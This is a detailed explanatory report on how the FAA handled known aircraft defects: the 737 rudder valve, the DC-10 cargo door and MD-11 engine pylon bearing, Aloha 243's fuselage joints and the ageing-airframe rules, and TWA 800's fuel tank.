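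Airlines complained that the FAA was ordering them to install a system that nobody had finished testing. Their complaint had merit, because the FAA issued the directive before Boeing had submitted a final design. The directive therefore lists the features the system must have and leaves the method for an FAA manager to approve later.

The order also mistakenly cancelled seven earlier directives from its effective date, 12 November 2002, although airlines had until 2008 to install the replacement. Less than a week before the order took effect, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737 Series Airplanes* (2002) restored four of them, including those that required the 1997 control units and the crew procedure. Without this correction, the interim protections would no longer have been mandatory for aircraft waiting for the new system. The new system later needed a further order of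 its own, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737 Airplanes* (2007).

### What the long service life allowed, and what it cost

The wreckage at Colorado Springs did not contain enough evidence to explain the crash. The rest came from a ground check 16 months later, a second crash after three and a half years and an upset after five. Investigators could combine this evidence because all the aircraft had the same valve design, which Boeing had carried over unchanged from the mid-1960s into the 737-300. A pilot's memory of a stiff pedal in 1996 could help explain a crash in 1991, and engineers could compare three valves on one test bench. If airlines had retired the 737 within a year or two of the first crash, as developers retire AI models, the case would probably have stayed unsolved.

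Combining the evidence in this way assumes that the events had a common cause. A sceptic could explain them separately, by a wind rotor at Colorado Springs, a pilot's mistake near Pittsburgh and a faulty yaw damper over Virginia. The main argument for a rudder reversal is that it accounts for all three events, but none of the three valves showed physical signs of a jam.

The fix also came in time to be useful. Although the FAA had approved the first 737s in December 1967, thousands of the aircraft still had years of flying ahead of them 35 years later. Boeing installed the new system in newly built 737s as well.

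Because the aircraft stayed in service so long, they also kept flying with a known hazard. More than 16 years passed between the ground check of July 1992 and the deadline of November 2008. The first directive in response, which required a leak test, took effect in March 1994, six months before flight 427 crashed. Parker had written in a 1966 engineering order, which came to light through lawsuits over the crash, that a change of dimensions would prevent "reverse flow". The company told the NTSB that the phrase probably meant excessive leakage, and that nobody had seen the valve reverse before 1992.

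Grounding the fleet until the new system was ready would have taken thousands of airliners out of service for years. Airlines could return the A320 to its previous software in a few hours, but the 737 had no earlier rudder system without the fault. Passengers therefore flew with the interim measures while Boeing designed a new system.

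## The DC-10 cargo door and the MD-11 engine pylon: warnings that stayed advisory

Airlines replaced the 737's rudder controls because FAA directives required it. Two decades earlier, the FAA had dealt with a defect in the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a three-engined wide-body airliner, without issuing a directive. After a rear cargo door blew off near Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972, the agency accepted a promise that airlines would modify the door voluntarily. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. In November 2025 an engine came off an MD-11, a derivative of the DC-10, 14 years after the manufacturer wrote to airlines about broken parts in the engine mounting.

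### A door that looked locked

The cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. The NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973) describes how an electric actuator drove four latches around rollers on the door sill. Once the latches were fully closed, their linkage had passed its dead point and rested against a stop, so pressure on the door could only push it harder against the stop. If the actuator halted too early, the pressure would instead push back through the linkage onto the actuator's support bracket, which was attached to the door by only two bolts.

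After closing the latches, a ramp worker pushed in a handle on the outside of the door. The handle closed a small vent door, moved a lockpin behind each latch and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If a latch was not fully closed, its pin could not slide into place. The handle should then have stayed out and the vent door should have stayed open, which would keep the aircraft from pressurising normally.

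These safeguards depended on a mechanism that could bend. In Detroit on 12 June 1972, the worker closing the rear hold of American Airlines flight 96 could not move the handle with normal force, so he pushed it with his knee. The handle went in, but the vent door sat slightly crooked. He showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft leave. The flight engineer never saw the door's warning light come on. The manufacturer later found that a force of about 120 pounds would close the handle without engaging the pins. The same force bent the tube that moved the pins until its end touched the warning light's switch, which had to move less than an eighth of an inch.

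Even an open vent door might not have prevented the failure. In another test, the nylon baggage curtain sealed the vent opening well enough to hold a pressure difference of about 5 pounds per square inch (psi). The manufacturer estimated that about 4.5 psi would break the two bolts if the latches were as far from closed as they were on flight 96.

The latches had stopped short because their motor received too little voltage. Three airlines had told McDonnell Douglas about failing latch actuators. On 30 May, 13 days before the flight, the company issued service bulletin 52-27, which recommended thicker wires. It gave flight delays as the reason, since ground staff had to work the latches by hand when the actuator failed. American Airlines had not yet done the work, and there was no airworthiness directive on DC-10 cargo doors.

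### Why losing a door could bring down the aircraft

The door broke away as flight 96 climbed through 11,750 feet. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above was still pressurised. Other holds on the DC-10 had vents to let cabin air escape, but this one had none, so the full pressure difference pushed down on the cabin floor. A difference of 5 psi, for example, would put about three and a half tonnes on each square metre of floor. Nine floor beams broke, and the floor sagged into the hold.

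The cables from the cockpit to the rudder, the elevators and the tail engine ran through those beams. The collapse cut some cables and jammed others. The pilots lost the rudder and the tail engine, and the elevators responded only sluggishly. They flew back to Detroit and approached at 160 to 165 knots to keep the aircraft from sinking too fast. After touchdown the aircraft veered off the right side of the runway, and the first officer regained some control by using full reverse thrust on the left engine alone. All 67 people on board survived, 11 with minor injuries.

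The floor that collapsed was in a lounge with no seats or passengers. A BEA history sheet contrasts this lightly loaded floor with the heavily loaded one in the 1974 accident. Both accidents involved the same venting problem.

Turkish Airlines flight 981 left Paris Orly for London on 3 March 1974. According to the BEA's *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, the cargo door came off about ten minutes after take-off, at about 11,000 feet. The loss of pressure wrecked the floor and threw six passengers out. The tail engine stopped, and the controls were too damaged for the crew to recover. The aircraft hit the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, at about 800 km/h.

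### A promise instead of a directive

The NTSB had asked the FAA for two changes on 6 July 1972, less than four weeks after the Windsor accident. It wanted a locking system that prevented anyone from closing the handle and vent door unless the pins were in place. It also wanted vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that a sudden loss of pressure in the hold would not endanger the flight, whatever the cause. Vents would have protected the aircraft even if the door opened again because of an unforeseen fault.

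The FAA's Administrator, John Shaffer, replied the next day in a letter that the NTSB printed with its report. He wrote that all DC-10-10 operators were testing the doors every 100 hours and would carry out two service bulletins within 300 hours. He added that the FAA was considering further changes, but that complete venting might not be feasible. The NTSB responded in its report that even partial venting might limit the damage to the floor and the controls.

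The FAA's Western Region had begun preparing a directive, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). The Administrator then spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and they agreed that a directive was unnecessary.

The agreement's 300-hour deadline was short, since a busy airliner flies that much in about a month. But an emergency directive could have set the same deadline and would also have applied to airlines that received their DC-10s later, as Turkish Airlines did. Shaffer's letter did not mention bulletin 52-37, which McDonnell Douglas had issued four days earlier. The bulletin included a support plate for the rear door, to stiffen the mechanism that had bent at Detroit.

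The French commission of inquiry found that the modifications on the Turkish aircraft were incomplete and insufficient. The support plate was missing, although the manufacturer's records showed the work as done. SKYbrary's *DC10, en-route, Paris France, 1974* likewise describes the unfinished corrections as "non-mandated". The official report's conclusions, which a website reproduces as the Accidents Investigation Branch's *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), state that all these risks had been evident since Windsor, nineteen months earlier, and that no effective correction had followed. (The interval was in fact nearly 21 months.)

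### What the FAA ordered after Paris

The FAA sent its first orders by telegram within four days of the crash. The table shows the main work the FAA required and when McDonnell Douglas had first recommended each item or, for the switch covers, revised its advice. The details come from a later version of the directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975).

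| Work on the cargo doors | Date of the service bulletin | Deadline in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker wires for the latch actuators (52-27) | 30 May 1972 | Before further flight |
| Inspection ports, placards and a functional check (A52-35) | 19 June 1972 | Before further flight |
| New strike plates, switch adjustment and, on the rear door, the support plate (52-37) | 3 July 1972 | Before further flight, unless the aircraft already had the rework of bulletin 52-49 |
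| Rework of the latching and warning systems (52-49) | 25 October 1973 | 1 July 1974 |
| Covers for the limit switches (52-54) | 14 April 1973 (revision) | 1 July 1974 |
| New warning system with proximity switches (52-109) | 10 September 1974 | Within 6,000 flight hours of an amendment of April 1975 |

The first three bulletins had been available for 20 months when flight 981 took off. The FAA could therefore make the work they described compulsory in March 1974 without any new engineering.

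Unlike the 1972 agreement, the directive also required a specially trained person to look through the inspection ports before each flight, confirm that the pins were in place and tell the crew. If the cabin pressurised abnormally after take-off, the pilots had to descend, release the pressure and land. An airline could stop the special door checks once all its DC-10s had the new warning system.

A second directive (FAA, 1974) required clearer door markings, further wiring changes and another viewing port. The FAA also placed the door modifications under what it called "an immediate FAA regulatory surveillance program", according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974). The French commission recommended more generally that the directive procedure take precedence whenever safety is at stake.

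### The engine that came off at Louisville

UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter bound for Hawaii, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025 when its left engine came off. Skores (2026), in *NTSB probes why a UPS jet lost an engine and crashed*, reported that surveillance video showed the engine rising over the wing and falling beside the runway. The aircraft climbed only about 30 feet before it hit a warehouse, a storage yard and a petroleum recycling plant. The three pilots and 11 people on the ground died, and a twelfth person on the ground died 51 days later, according to Aerospace News' *NTSB* (2026). Some published death totals are therefore 14 and others 15.

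The engine hung from a pylon under the wing, and the pylon came off with it. Two metal lugs at the rear of the pylon enclosed a spherical bearing. According to The Air Current, the bearing's outer ring, or race, contains a ball that can move independently of the surrounding parts. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the part helps relieve high loads and vibration.

Investigators found that the race had broken all the way around and both lugs had fractured. The cracks in the race began on its inner surface. Fatigue, the gradual growth of cracks under repeated loads, accounted for about 75 percent of the fracture, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Update on UPS MD-11 Investigation*. The lugs also showed signs of fatigue and overstress.

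### Boeing's letter of 2011

Boeing, which bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had described such breakages in a service letter of 7 February 2011. Austrian Wings' *Absturz der MD-11F von UPS* (2026) reproduces in German the NTSB's account of the letter. Airlines had reported four broken races on three aircraft. Each crack had begun at a recess designed into the race's inner surface and had split the race into two pieces, which moved apart along the bearing's axis. Mechanics had noticed the failures because the pieces stuck out beyond the lugs.

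Boeing told airlines that visual inspections of the rear mount, normally done every 60 months, would cover the bearing, and it added a check for protruding pieces to the maintenance manual. It also offered a redesigned bearing without the recess and recommended fitting it when an old one became unserviceable, but it did not forbid airlines from replacing a broken bearing with another of the old design. According to the NTSB's summary in FlightGlobal, Boeing had concluded that a broken bearing "would not result in a safety of flight condition".

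Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the FAA and the NTSB, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had called failures of this race a safety-of-flight condition in a 1980 service bulletin. Boeing may have had a good engineering reason for its milder view in 2011, but the published accounts do not give one.

UPS reviewed Boeing's advice in 2008 and 2011, and both times relied on the manufacturer's assessment. At the NTSB's hearing in May 2026, David Springer, the airline's senior director of engineering, testified that the broken races had damaged the lugs around them, and that this damage led to the accident. Aviation Week reported that the 2011 letter did not mention damage to lugs. An airline could therefore read the letter without learning that a broken bearing race could weaken the parts holding up the engine.

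Documents that the NTSB released in July 2026 show that UPS never required the detailed bearing inspections that Boeing had recommended. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reports that UPS blamed this on Boeing's statement about flight safety, and that Boeing has acknowledged misjudging the risk. The two companies, which both have an interest in the outcome, still disagree about the maintenance guidance, according to Betz (2026), in *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*. UPS is right that Boeing understated the danger, but Boeing had still recommended that UPS inspect the bearing.

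### Grounding and return to service

UPS stopped flying its MD-11s three days after the crash, and the FAA grounded the type in the United States the next day. The FAA soon extended the ban to the DC-10 and the MD-10, a converted DC-10. The MD-11 was developed from the DC-10, so there was reason to suspect that the older aircraft had the same weakness. More than 60 MD-11s belonging to UPS, FedEx and Western Global were idle, according to FreightWaves' *Part that broke in UPS cargo jet crash had history of failure*.

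The ban on the MD-11 lasted about six months. In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the type to service, which requires airlines to replace a structural component before an aircraft flies again. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that FedEx had developed a new part with Boeing. The airline planned to remove the pylons from its parked aircraft and ship them to Memphis and Indianapolis, where mechanics would replace the bearings.

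FedEx had said that the grounding could cost it up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. FedEx has 29 MD-11s and intends to fly them until 2032. UPS chose to retire its MD-11 fleet, which it had been shrinking since 2023. Morgan McGarvey, a congressman from Kentucky, wanted the FAA to ground the type permanently.

The NTSB usually publishes its final report 18 to 24 months after an accident, so its report on flight 2976 may not appear until the second half of 2027. The FAA acted before investigators had established the probable cause, as it did with the 737 rudder.

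### The case for leaving a warning advisory

Before Windsor, Service Bulletin 52-27 looked like many others, recommending thicker wires to prevent delays. Most reported faults do not indicate an unsafe condition. If the FAA required every recommended change, airlines would pay for work that made little difference to safety, and their mechanics would have less time for the few defects that can destroy an aircraft. The two-part test for a directive exists partly to keep such work voluntary.

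Anyone deciding whether to order closer inspections of the bearing also had to consider the risk of the work itself. On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and crashed at Chicago. Guzzetti said that the airline had earlier removed the engine to inspect the same kind of bearing that later broke at Louisville. Mechanics then damaged the aircraft by improperly using a forklift to reinstall it. Authorities grounded 274 DC-10s worldwide, and the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc., Chicago-O'Hare International Airport, DC-10-10* (1979) includes an appendix on the suspension of the type certificate.

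These arguments justify the status of bulletin 52-27 before 12 June 1972, but not afterwards. By July the FAA knew that a door could open in flight, that the collapsing floor could cut the controls and that 120 pounds of force could hide the fault. A ramp worker could make the same mistake on any DC-10 with the same door, so the case met both parts of the test.

The bearing was a harder case. Four failures on three aircraft made further failures likely, but the FAA also had to find that a broken race was unsafe. No engine had come off in the cases Boeing described, and Boeing's assessment gave the agency a reason not to act. If the agency had known about the damaged lugs or relied on the 1980 bulletin, it could have concluded from the same four failures that a broken race was unsafe.

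### What an order would have changed

A directive in 1972 would have made the door modifications a condition of flying. It would not have guaranteed that the Turkish aircraft had its support plate, because an inspector who trusted the manufacturer's records would have thought the plate was there. Turkey's authorities would also have had to enforce the American order. The check before each flight would have been more reliable and would probably have saved flight 981, because a trained person looking through the port could see whether the pins were in place, whatever the records showed. McDonnell Douglas had published the instructions for the inspection ports a week after Windsor, so the FAA could have ordered this check that summer.

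For the MD-11, the FAA would first have had to question Boeing's assessment. Preparing a directive might have helped it do so, because its engineers would have had to decide for themselves whether the condition was unsafe, and airlines could have commented with their own findings. The NTSB's investigation found ten more in-service failures of the bearing. A directive requiring operators to report broken races could have brought such cases together, and perhaps reports of damage to the lugs as well.

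The effect would then have depended on what the FAA ordered. Replacing every old bearing would probably have prevented the accident, because it would have removed the recess where the four reported cracks began. Some doubt remains about whether the 2011 design was good enough, because FedEx and Boeing decided to develop another part in 2026. Compulsory visual checks every 60 months would have offered less protection. Mechanics could see the failure only after the race had broken completely and its pieces had moved, and by then the lugs might already be cracking. If the race on the UPS aircraft broke soon after a check, the engine could have come off even though the airline had obeyed the order.

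## Aloha Airlines Flight 243 and the rules for old airframes

When a fuselage joint on an old Boeing 737 failed in April 1988, the FAA already had a directive on such joints, whereas it had none on the MD-11's engine bearings when one of them broke. But the 737 directive covered only two of the twelve joints that Boeing wanted airlines to inspect, and the joint that failed was not one of those two.

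On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243, a 737-200, was flying from Hilo to Honolulu with 95 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, about 18 feet of the cabin skin and structure behind the entrance door tore away at 24,000 feet. The escaping air carried a flight attendant out of the aircraft to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The captain took over the controls, descended quickly and landed on Maui. The Los Angeles Times' *Aloha Jetliner’s Damage Greater Than Suspected* reported that seven floor members and a control cable had also broken, and that one of the two engines had failed.

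The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each. The FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711* describes two chances to notice the damage that day. The first officer had walked around the aircraft before dawn and found nothing unusual, and the airline did not require crews to look again between flights. Later a passenger saw a crack in the skin near the door as she boarded, but did not mention it to the crew.

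### How the joint came apart

The skin of a 737 consists of panels, each overlapping the one below by about three inches in a joint called a lap splice. On the first 291 aircraft, Boeing bonded the overlapping edges with adhesive and fastened them with three rows of rivets. The adhesive was supposed to carry the load from the cabin pressure, which stretches the fuselage on every flight.

The adhesive came on a cloth and cured at room temperature, so workers had to store it at dry-ice temperature until shortly before they used it. Sometimes it cured too early, moisture condensed in the joint during assembly, or the surfaces were badly prepared. As a result, some areas bonded weakly and others not at all, and inspectors could not predict where. Moisture then got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which loosened more of the bond.

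Where the bond had failed, the rivets had to carry the load. Their heads sat flush with the skin in cone-shaped recesses that went through the full thickness of the upper panel, leaving a knife edge at the bottom of each hole where stress concentrated. As the cabin was pressurised and depressurised over many flights, fatigue cracks started at many neighbouring holes in the same row.

An inspector can easily overlook a crack that has only just emerged from under a rivet head. But when two such cracks meet, the metal around them has to carry more load, and that metal is cracked as well. The small cracks can therefore link up suddenly into a long one. In a letter to Aloha, the NTSB wrote that this had probably happened at stringer 10 on the left side, and that the result was one or more large cracks like the one the passenger saw. (Stringers are stiffeners that run the length of the fuselage,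 and engineers use their numbers to identify the joints.)

The end state is called widespread fatigue damage. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), the rule that eventually followed from the accident, defines it as fatigue cracks in several places at once, large and dense enough that the structure no longer has the residual strength the regulations require. Residual strength is the load a damaged structure must still bear without failing.

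### The crack that was supposed to stop

Boeing's designers had expected the skin might crack. They lined it with tear straps, metal strips meant to turn a running crack aside so that a flap of skin would open and let the pressure out safely. The design should have kept the hole smaller than about 40 inches, according to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive. Several tests and the fleet's record seemed to confirm this.

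The assumption also affected inspections. From 1978 the FAA required new designs to come with inspections based on how fast cracks would grow, and it had manufacturers draw up similar programmes for eleven older types, including the 737. Engineers left the thin fuselage skin out of the 737's programme. They reasoned that everyone would notice if a crack opened a flap, so nobody needed to search for cracks beforehand.

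A strap can stop a single crack if the metal beyond it is sound. On flight 243, the joint had cracks at many rivets, a condition the designers had not allowed for. The straps may not have been sound either. Boeing had attached them with the same cold bonding process, and reports of straps coming loose had begun in 1974. *Boeing 737 Fuselage Structural Integrity Program* (1989) describes adhesive failures both in the lap splices and in the parts meant to stop a tear.

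### Two joints out of twelve

Airlines had first reported corrosion in the lap joints in 1970, only a few years after the 737 entered service. Boeing issued a service bulletin on sealing the joints, which helped only partly. In 1972 it changed the design. From the 292nd aircraft onwards, the joint was thicker and the rivets carried the load without help from adhesive.

The flight 243 aircraft was the 152nd 737 built. A change on the production line did not help it, so it and the other early 737s depended on inspections. Boeing recommended checks for corrosion in 1972 and added checks for fatigue cracks in 1974, before anyone had found such cracks in service. By 1987 airlines had found them at stringer 4 on both sides and at stringers 10 and 14 on the right. Boeing raised its bulletin, which covered the joints at six stringers on each side, to alert status.

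The FAA's 1987 directive, 87-21-08, required the inspections only at stringer 4, left and right. At the NTSB's public hearing, an FAA employee explained that, based on the available statistics, stringer 4 was the most likely to crack, and that the agency had also considered how much work the inspections would take. Both are normal considerations in writing a directive. But airlines had already found cracks at stringer 10 on the right. The aircraft is symmetrical, so stringer 10 on the left, where the cabin tore open, had the same joint.

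A wider order might not have saved the aircraft. Aloha had inspected and repaired the joint at stringer 4 on the right, as the directive required. After the accident, investigators found cracks there along the top row of rivets, and their analysis showed that the cracks had been large enough to detect at the time of the inspection. The directive called for an eddy current test, in which a probe creates small electric currents in the metal and a crack disturbs them. The airline's records do not show whether mechanics did the test badly or skipped it. If the order had also covered stringer 10, they could have missed the cracks there too.

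### What the NTSB said of the airline and the regulator

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. Contributing factors were that the airline's managers had not supervised the maintenance staff properly and that the FAA had not properly evaluated the programme, as the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reported. The NTSB also cited the narrow scope of the 1987 directive and the lack of a complete terminating action, or permanent repair, for the aircraft already built. Boeing had known since the early 1970s that the bonded joint was poor but had not devised such a repair, and the FAA had not required one.

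Aloha's maintenance programme, which the FAA had approved, scheduled a heavy check every 15,000 flight hours, while Boeing recommended one every 20,000. But fatigue in a pressurised cabin depends on the number of flights, and Aloha's hops between islands were so short that its aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed. Even with the shorter interval, they made about one and a half times as many flights between checks as Boeing's schedule allowed for, which is the figure in the NTSB's recommendation letter.

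The airline also split each heavy check into 52 packages, did parts of the work overnight and took eight years to complete the cycle. Boeing had intended mechanics to have the whole aircraft opened up for several weeks, but Aloha's mechanics never did, and they knew that every aircraft had to fly the next morning. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, popped rivets and flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 Aloha had, and the NTSB concluded that staff had come to see signs of corrosion as normal. Two more of the airline's 737s were beyond economical repair.

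Boeing had already inspected Aloha's fleet and told the airline about the "deteriorated condition" of its most heavily used 737s. Boeing preferred to discuss the findings only with Aloha, and the FAA inspector responsible for the airline was denied access to them.

After the accident, the FAA received reports of cracks from across the 737 fleet, so Aloha was not the only airline whose inspections had missed them. A mechanic checking a lap joint examines a long row of nearly identical rivets, often from scaffolding and in poor light, and after many checks that find no cracks, tends to expect none. The FAA has since concluded that repeated inspections of a structure with a known fatigue problem are inherently unreliable over the long term, and that terminating action is preferable.

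### Replacing inspections with modifications

After the accident the FAA held a conference on ageing aircraft and set up a task force of airlines, manufacturers and authorities. Congress passed the Aging Airplane Safety Act in October 1991, which required airlines to show that their maintenance of age-sensitive parts had been adequate and timely. The FAA's guidance on the later rule, *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), describes the resulting programme for old airframes.

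One part, the Mandatory Modification Program, dealt with the missing terminating action. Participants reviewed each existing service bulletin to decide whether inspections were enough or whether airlines should have to make the permanent repair. The FAA then issued directives requiring the chosen work. Other parts of the programme required airlines to control corrosion and reassess old repairs. The FAA also had manufacturers stop classifying fuselage skin as a place where damage would be obvious, and had them add inspections of the skin.

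A series of directives on the 737's lap joints began in 1988. Two of them, issued in 2002, required airlines to cut out and replace certain areas of the joint. The redesigned joint had been in production for 30 years by then.

Mechanics meanwhile found widespread fatigue damage in other types, often by luck. In July 2003 a mechanic preparing a 737 for painting found that cracks along a lap joint had linked up over as much as 10 inches. That summer a DC-9 lost cabin pressure at 25,000 feet because of cracks in the rear pressure bulkhead, the wall that closes off the back of the cabin.

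A Boeing 727 came close to a similar failure in 1998. A Delta technician working nearby noticed two short cracks in its lower skin, and when mechanics took the joint apart they found a hidden crack 20 inches long. Boeing had recommended inspecting this area in 1993, but the FAA did not make the inspection compulsory until June 1998. Under its order, this aircraft's first check was not due for another year plus 3,000 flights.

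Between the Aloha accident and November 2010, the FAA issued about 100 directives on widespread fatigue damage. About a quarter were too urgent to wait for public comment. The FAA later had to replace most of them with directives requiring wider inspections or modifications, because the original inspections were not enough.

### The limit of validity

Each of these directives followed the discovery of a weak place, whereas the FAA's rule of November 2010 was meant to find the weak places first. It requires the manufacturer to set a limit of validity for each type, expressed in flights, flight hours or both. The manufacturer must show through tests and analysis that, with the necessary maintenance, widespread fatigue damage will not occur before an aircraft reaches that limit. An airline may not fly an aircraft beyond the limit unless a higher one has been approved.

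The rule is based on the idea that engineers can specify the maintenance an aircraft needs only for ages they have studied. According to the FAA, an airline could in theory fly a properly maintained aircraft for ever, but the aircraft needs more maintenance as it ages. For any susceptible part of the structure, engineers estimate the point at which half the fleet would have developed widespread fatigue damage if nobody intervened. Tiny cracks first form over a long period while the structure keeps its full strength. Then the cracks grow and the structure weakens. Because half the aircraft would be unsafe by the estimated point, airlines must modify the part well before then, and where inspections can help, airlines must begin them even earlier.

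The rule's default limit for the 737 is 75,000 flights, which applies if the manufacturer has no approved limit by the deadline. The Aloha aircraft had made 14,680 more flights than that. A 737 flying six times a day would reach 75,000 flights in about 34 years, but at Aloha's average of 13 flights a day it would take less than 16. The default for an A320-200 is 48,000 flights or 60,000 hours.

AviationPros' *FAA Adopts “Comprehensive Solution” to Widespread Fatigue on Aging Aircraft* (2010), a press release on the rule, reported 4,198 affected aircraft on the US register, very few of which were likely to reach their limits. The FAA expected the rule to force only one aircraft into retirement over 20 years, at a present-value cost of $3.6 million. It had first assumed manufacturers would set the limits at the design service goal, the life they had planned for when designing the aircraft,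 but some told the agency they intended to set them 33 to 180 percent higher.

The limit retires only one aircraft in 20 years. Most of its practical effect comes from the modifications and inspections that a manufacturer must specify to justify a high limit, which the FAA can then make compulsory by directive. These matter more than the limit itself because an aircraft can crack before reaching it. The 727 with the 20-inch crack had made 55,439 flights, fewer than the 60,000 that later became the default limit for its type.

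Several airlines wanted the FAA to withdraw the rule. American Airlines, the cargo carrier Lynden and the airlines' trade association said that no catastrophic accident since Aloha had been directly attributable to widespread fatigue damage, and that such damage had been only one factor in the Aloha accident. UPS and others argued that existing programmes were already sufficient. Boeing supported the rule. The FAA replied that several aircraft had suffered major structural failures in flight. Its list includes three that lost their wings while fighting forest fires, killing eight crew members, but no fatal airliner accident after 1988.

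One possible example is the China Airlines 747 that broke up over the Taiwan Strait in May 2002, most probably because cracks had grown from many scratches that mechanics had left under a repair 22 years earlier. The final rule would not have addressed this directly, since the FAA had dropped the proposed requirement to evaluate most repairs for widespread fatigue damage; separate rules cover repairs.

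The FAA justified the cost by counting only the savings from fewer emergency directives, which it valued at $4.8 million, and did not rely on prevented accidents.

### How long airliners last

Airliners often serve for two decades or more. *What Is The Average Lifespan Of A Boeing Passenger Plane?*, an article on the motoring website Jalopnik, puts the average age of the world's jets at around 10 to 12 years over the past two decades. By its estimate, replacing a 737 typically starts to make financial sense after about 20 years, and replacing a wide-body after about 25. These are rough planning figures, and individual aircraft can fly safely for much longer if airlines maintain them.

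Production runs are long too. Aircraft Commerce's *Aircraft Owner’s & Operator’s Guide*, a trade publication, counts 1,988 second-generation 737s (the -300, -400 and -500) built between January 1984 and December 1999. They share 80 percent of their spare parts with the 737-200. Boeing still builds later versions of the 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967.

A fix therefore has many years to prevent harm. A 737 delivered in December 1999 that served for 20 years would have flown with the new rudder system for 11 of them, even if its airline had waited until the last permitted month to install it.

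Age also produces defects that were absent when the authority approved the design. The Aloha aircraft's joint passed every test in the 1960s and held for years. Since 1998, new designs have needed evidence from a full-scale fatigue test that widespread fatigue damage will not occur within the planned life. In this test, engineers load and unload a complete airframe many thousands of times. The test can reproduce 20 years of flights in far less time, but it does not expose the airframe to 20 years of damp, salty air. Corrosion had allowed the fatigue cracks on flight 243 to form, and airlines still depend on mechanics to look for corrosion and recognise what it means.

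## TWA Flight 800: how a lesson reaches aircraft not yet designed

TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on the evening of 17 July 1996, about 12 minutes after leaving New York for Paris. All 230 people on board died. The aircraft was nearly 25 years old, and age had probably contributed to its loss, as it had to the damage on the Aloha aircraft.

Several witnesses reported seeing a missile, so the FBI and the NTSB led the investigation together. Investigators found no evidence of a bomb or missile in the wreckage, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-100*, an account of the crash and its consequences. The NTSB concluded that the breakup had begun with an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre tank. It considered ignition by lightning, a meteor or a missile fragment very unlikely, according to its findings, which the FAA reproduces.

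### Warm vapour in a nearly empty tank

Jet fuel burns as a vapour mixed with air. In a fuel tank, the vapour collects above the liquid, in a space engineers call the ullage. If the ratio of vapour to air is within a certain range, a spark can make the mixture explode.

The centre tank of this 747 could hold 12,890 gallons, but the flight to Paris did not need that fuel, so the tank contained only about 50 gallons left over, which the engines could not use. Two air conditioning units directly beneath the tank had been running for about two and a half hours in warm weather before departure, and their heat evaporated some of the fuel. When the NTSB repeated the flight with a similar 747, the ullage (the space above the fuel) reached 63°C just before the aircraft began to taxi.

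The centre tank loses heat slowly, so it was still warm when the aircraft reached 13,700 feet. The NTSB's *TWA 800 Overview* puts the vapour at 38 to 53°C at the time of the accident and says it could have ignited at 36°C. Under these conditions, very little energy was needed to ignite the vapour, so even static electricity was a plausible source, and investigators could not use the strength of a spark to narrow down the possibilities.

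The NTSB thought the most likely source of ignition was the system that measures the fuel. Probes in the tank work at a few volts, but their wires run to the cockpit in bundles with higher-voltage wires, so a short circuit could have sent 115 volts into the tank. The manufacturer had shown that the probes withstood several thousand volts without sparking, but sulphur in jet fuel can leave deposits on the electrical contacts. On some aircraft models, probes that had passed a 2,000-volt test when new sparked at as little as 50 volts after more than 30 years in service.

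The deposits would not have affected the fuel gauge, so nobody would have noticed them before the short circuit. Investigators could not prove that either fault had occurred on flight 800.

### The assumption that failed

Designers had accepted that the vapour in a tank would sometimes be flammable and had relied on keeping every ignition source out. The certification standard, section 25.981 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, was then called "Fuel tank temperature". It required manufacturers to show that no part of the tank's interior could get hot enough to ignite the fuel, even after a probable failure. It set no limit on how often the vapour could be flammable.

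Engineers considered the parts in the tank explosion-proof, so airlines left them alone until one stopped working. After the crash, investigators inspected dozens of aircraft of various models and found contaminated probes, wrongly assembled pumps and deteriorating wires. The NTSB listed the reliance on preventing ignition and Boeing's placement of heat sources under the tank as contributing factors.

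The industry had not questioned this approach after an earlier explosion. In May 1990 the centre tank of a Philippine Airlines 737 blew up as the aircraft was being pushed back from the gate in Manila, killing eight people. Investigators never identified the ignition source. As a precaution, 737 operators stopped running fuel pumps for long periods in an empty centre tank. This did nothing about the warm vapour, and it applied only to the 737, although most other airliners had air conditioning equipment in a similar position.

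### Searching for every spark

SFAR 88, a special regulation of May 2001, required manufacturers to look for defects. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) required companies holding design approvals for certain airliners to show that their fuel tank systems ruled out ignition sources, and to write maintenance and inspection instructions. The same requirements applied to companies that had designed later modifications.

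The FAA then ordered corrections type by type. It has issued more than 150 directives on fuel tank ignition since the accident. On older 737s and 747s, for instance, it required airlines either to separate the fuel gauge wires from high-power wires or to install a device that keeps excess voltage out of the tank.

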